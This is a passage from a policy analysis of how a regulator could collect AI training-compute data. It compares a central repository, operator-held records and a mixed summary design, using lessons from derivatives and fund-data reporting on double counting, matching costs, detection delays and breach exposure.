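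In the study, experts compared the options without testing them, and the consultation version says it was too early to estimate costs. Later practice is also inconclusive. The research firm Finadium, summarizing the FSB's 2019 progress report, says that authorities were increasingly combining data from several repositories. That suggests many were still combining the data themselves five years after the FSB had called this the worst option.

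The FSB also found that when two repositories hold reports of the same trade, an authority can remove the duplicate only if it has the individual records rather than totals. Compute summaries would have the same problem. If a cloud company rented 10,000 chips from another operator and then rented them to a developer, and both companies reported the developer's use, the developer's total would be twice the true figure. The rule should therefore require only the company that bills the final customer to report the use, and the summary should identify the company that runs the chips.

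Regulators may be unable to match records even when every record is sent to a repository. In the EU, both parties to a derivatives contract generally must report it. A-Team Insight reported that about 47 percent of open derivatives, or 20 million contracts, had no matching second report in early 2021. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) shows that the number of unmatched reports has since fallen significantly. But S&P Global (2025) reported that 35 percent of trade identifiers for securities lending and similar deals were still unmatched at the end of 2024.

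Matching is also expensive. ESMA concluded that the cost of trade reporting depends mainly on how regulators design the rules, not on the volume of data, and identified two-sided reporting as one of the three largest causes. It put the current cost to firms at €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey. A single framework in which firms report each trade once would reduce that cost by 22 to 24 percent. A compute regulator can add up a customer's use from the operators' reports alone, so it should ask the developer for a second report only when a run is large enough to justify the expense.

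ESMA faced a choice closer to this one when it planned a new system for investment fund data. Its *Final Report on the integrated collection of funds’ data* (2026) considers collection by national authorities alone, national collection with a central EU hub, and direct reporting to a central system. ESMA chose national collection with a hub because authorities considered it the most cost-effective and wanted to keep direct contact with the firms they supervise.

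This supports local collection but not the mixed design's reliance on summaries, since the hub would receive all the reported data. ESMA also found that the hub would not save the authorities money, because they would have to pay for it while maintaining their national systems. Total costs would probably rise at first. The authorities expected the hub to help them see risks that are hidden in separate national datasets. A new compute regulator has no old systems to maintain, so the mixed design should cost it less than a full central store.

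### How the designs compare

The next table applies to the divided run, with a summary threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Central repository | Records on request | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of divided runs | Good, if companies share an identifier | Poor without a tip | Good for customers above the threshold |
| Delay | First warning on day 38, total on day 64 | Total on about day 134 | First warning on day 43, total on day 64 |
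| Completeness | Every reported job | Whatever operators find when asked | Totals for large customers, with details on request |
| Cost | Highest | Lowest if requests are rare | In between, mostly for staff |
| Exposure if breached | Dates, sizes and sites of all jobs | Records from past requests | Weekly totals for about 500 accounts |
| Dependence on operators' honesty | High, but they must cheat before an inquiry | Highest, since they can wait for a request | High, but they must cheat before an inquiry |

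The best reason to build a central repository is that analysts can use it to answer questions nobody anticipated. An analyst who learns of a new way to disguise training can search every job from the past year that same afternoon. In the mixed design, the analyst would have to query 105 operators and wait for their answers. That would be too slow if such searches were common, but a few each year would hardly justify keeping every job record in one place.

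Keeping records with operators leaves little for anyone to steal, and the regulator needs a reason before it looks at a customer's affairs. This design would also answer much of the constitutional objection to the CAT. But when a run is divided among operators, each operator's records look normal, so the regulator has no reason to request them. A country that chose this design would have to rely on employees to report such runs or accept that it might never find them.

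The mixed design gives the regulator the same total on the same day as a central repository, using about 26,000 short summaries a year. A breach would still be possible. *Training compute thresholds* points out that outsiders can verify compute use without access to a model's design or training data, so a thief would learn neither from any of these records. But the weekly totals would show which developer had begun a large run, with which operator and at what rate.

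Monthly summaries would reveal less about a run's progress. Fund managers similarly warned ESMA that daily reports could help outsiders reverse-engineer their investment strategies, and several suggested monthly reports instead. In the example, a summary every 30 days would reveal the excess on day 61, three days sooner than weekly summaries, but only because day 60 happens to fall just after the total passes the limit. With different reporting dates, the regulator might not have learned of the excess until about day 88, just before the run ended.
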